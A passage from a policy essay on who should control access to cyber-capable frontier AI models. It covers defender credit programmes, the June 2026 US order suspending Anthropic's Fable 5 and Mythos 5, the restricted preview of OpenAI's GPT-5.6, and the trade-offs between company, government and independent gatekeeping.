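| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program | $10 million | Teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws |
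| Free Claude Max subscriptions | Up to $12 million at the list price | Up to 10,000 open-source contributors, for six months |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Organisations that help secure open-source software |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Utilities, local governments, small banks, non-profits and others |

If about 200 organisations shared the Glasswing credits equally, each would get $500,000, enough for nearly 1,200 long runs with Mythos Preview at an estimated $425 per run. OpenAI's grants were much smaller, and the company named four security companies, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, as the first recipients. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) then announced a commitment 100 times as large. It starts in the United States, and OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months. It includes training and technical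 help, since a small water company may have nobody who knows how to use a security model.

Most of these programmes favour people with an established record. A maintainer normally needs a project with 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly downloads to qualify for the free Claude subscription (Willison, 2026, *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*). Anthropic invites maintainers of less visible but important software to apply anyway. A student with no record is unlikely to qualify for any of these programmes.

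Anthropic donated $4 million in cash, which, unlike credits, can pay maintainers for their time. The donations came to 4 cents for each dollar of Glasswing credit. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that $2.5 million went to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

The need for these subsidies weakens the case for price as a safety measure. If a provider raised its prices tenfold and gave vetted defenders enough credits to cover the increase, an $85 run would cost $850. Defenders with credits would lose nothing, a student without credits would probably give up, and the ransomware crew, with its break-even price of $10,560, would keep attacking. To hand out the credits, the provider would also have to identify the defenders. It could then restrict the dangerous capability to them and leave the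 price unchanged for everyone else.

Raising prices while giving honest users credits to offset the increase could work better against spam, because a small increase can make it unprofitable. But millions of ordinary users would then need credits, and the provider could not assess them all.

### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the US government imposed a much broader restriction than any Anthropic had chosen for itself. The table includes the restrictions on OpenAI's next model, which followed two weeks later.

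| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' early access to new frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
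| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 8 July | The government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on a Friday and took effect immediately. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not detail the security concern. Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as the company later confirmed.

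Anthropic tested other models on the software flaws in the Amazon researchers' report that had prompted the order, and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also identify them. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. All of these models remained on sale, so if Anthropic is right, the order did almost nothing to stop this particular misuse. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, however, and the government may have had undisclosed concerns.

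The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. Some American organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and Anthropic was still arranging access for its international partners when the order ended.

The uncertainty continued after the models came back. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A foreign hospital or bank that builds a system on an American model now has to plan for losing access to the model without notice.

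### What would it take to check everyone's nationality?

The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from everyone who wanted to keep using Fable. If 200 million people had applied, software had handled 99% of them, and staff had spent ten minutes on each of the rest, the reviews would have taken about 333,000 hours. Finishing them in the 18 days the order lasted would have required about 2,300 reviewers working eight hours every day. Anthropic would also have had to store or process 200 million people's documents.

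Business customers would be harder still, because many people can use a model through one company account. Greenberg Traurig says a company might have to control access through its internal tools and AI agents as well as direct logins. If a foreign engineer in Chicago can send requests to a restricted model through such a tool, that may count as an export even though nothing leaves the country. The company would need to know the nationality of every employee and contractor who can reach the model. It would also have to stop its software from switching automatically to a newly restricted version. A small firm without a compliance department would probably switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did.

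The task is far easier for a programme with a few hundred known members. This may help explain why some American organisations got Mythos 5 back several days before the public got Fable.

### OpenAI's preview for 20 companies

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public in late June, but the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. In a memo reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

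Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies took part in the GPT-5.6 preview. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to this kind of process becoming the norm, saying it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the preview because it expected cooperation to lead to a wider release within weeks. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The government cleared a broad launch 12 days after the preview began.

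For most users, 12 days was a short wait, but it was also too short to give defenders much of a head start. If they fixed 10% of the remaining flaws a month, the rate estimated from Anthropic's open-source scan, they would have fixed about 4% in that time. The stronger reason for the delay was that it let CAISI test the model before the public could use it, and CAISI could have done that without a list of approved customers.

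Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's experience. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no such request is truly voluntary once the government has shown what it can do to a company. The think tank cannot show that OpenAI would have refused without Anthropic's example, but OpenAI had seen its competitor lose two products overnight.

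### Who should choose the recipients?

The developer knows most about its model and can act quickly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without waiting for a law, and even several critics of company control approve of that decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, calls it commendable but not a system of governance, since the next developer may be less careful. Just Security finds it alarming that the government had to rely on a company's goodwill. The *Position Paper* (2024) on access to AI models warns that too little caution can increase the risks, while too much can concentrate power or hold back important research.

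Another objection is that companies may have commercial reasons for restrictions they justify on safety grounds. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* observes that OpenAI and Meta both cited safety while keeping their strongest models closed. OpenAI approved the release of its open-weight GPT-OSS partly because the model was weaker than GPT-5, which OpenAI began selling two days later. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that the response to Mythos could strengthen the companies that already lead.

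In reply, a company can point to the sales it gives up. UN Today criticizes Anthropic's power to choose who got Mythos Preview first, but accepts that Anthropic gave up revenue to control this. OpenAI also argued against limiting GPT-5.6. This reply is convincing for limits on who can buy a hosted model, because a company usually earns more from a wide release. It is much less convincing for keeping the weights closed, which prevents competitors from selling the same model. Keeping them closed may still be right on safety grounds, but the decision needs more outside evidence because the company profits from it.

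The subsidies can also serve both OpenAI's commercial interests and its users' security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the billion dollars is credit for OpenAI's own products, which probably costs the company less than the list price to provide. A utility that builds its security work around Daybreak gets protection while the credits last and may start paying when they run out.

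Governments have a stronger claim than companies to decide questions of national security, and they can have information that companies lack. But they also have interests of their own. US intelligence agencies can use the same models to attack other countries' computers, so a government might want to delay the repair of a flaw it is exploiting. A government can also favour its political allies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be difficult to detect under an unpublished framework. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the June order as partly a display of government power, with Anthropic as the public example.

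The think tank would let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, as long as it discloses the restriction and the courts can review it. Congress might also be able to overturn the restriction. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In June, such rules could have forced the Commerce Department to explain its concern, although users would still have been without Fable while a court considered the case.

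An independent body would not sell models or run an intelligence service. It would need access to company secrets and enough experts to keep up with new releases. It could approve the companies' admission criteria and hear appeals from people they reject, including the forum member whom OpenAI's support staff could not help. It could not sensibly choose every customer itself, since OpenAI alone had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak by September. If the body were American, users elsewhere would still depend on decisions made in the United States. The European lawmakers who objected to the "kill switch" concluded that the European Union needs its own AI.
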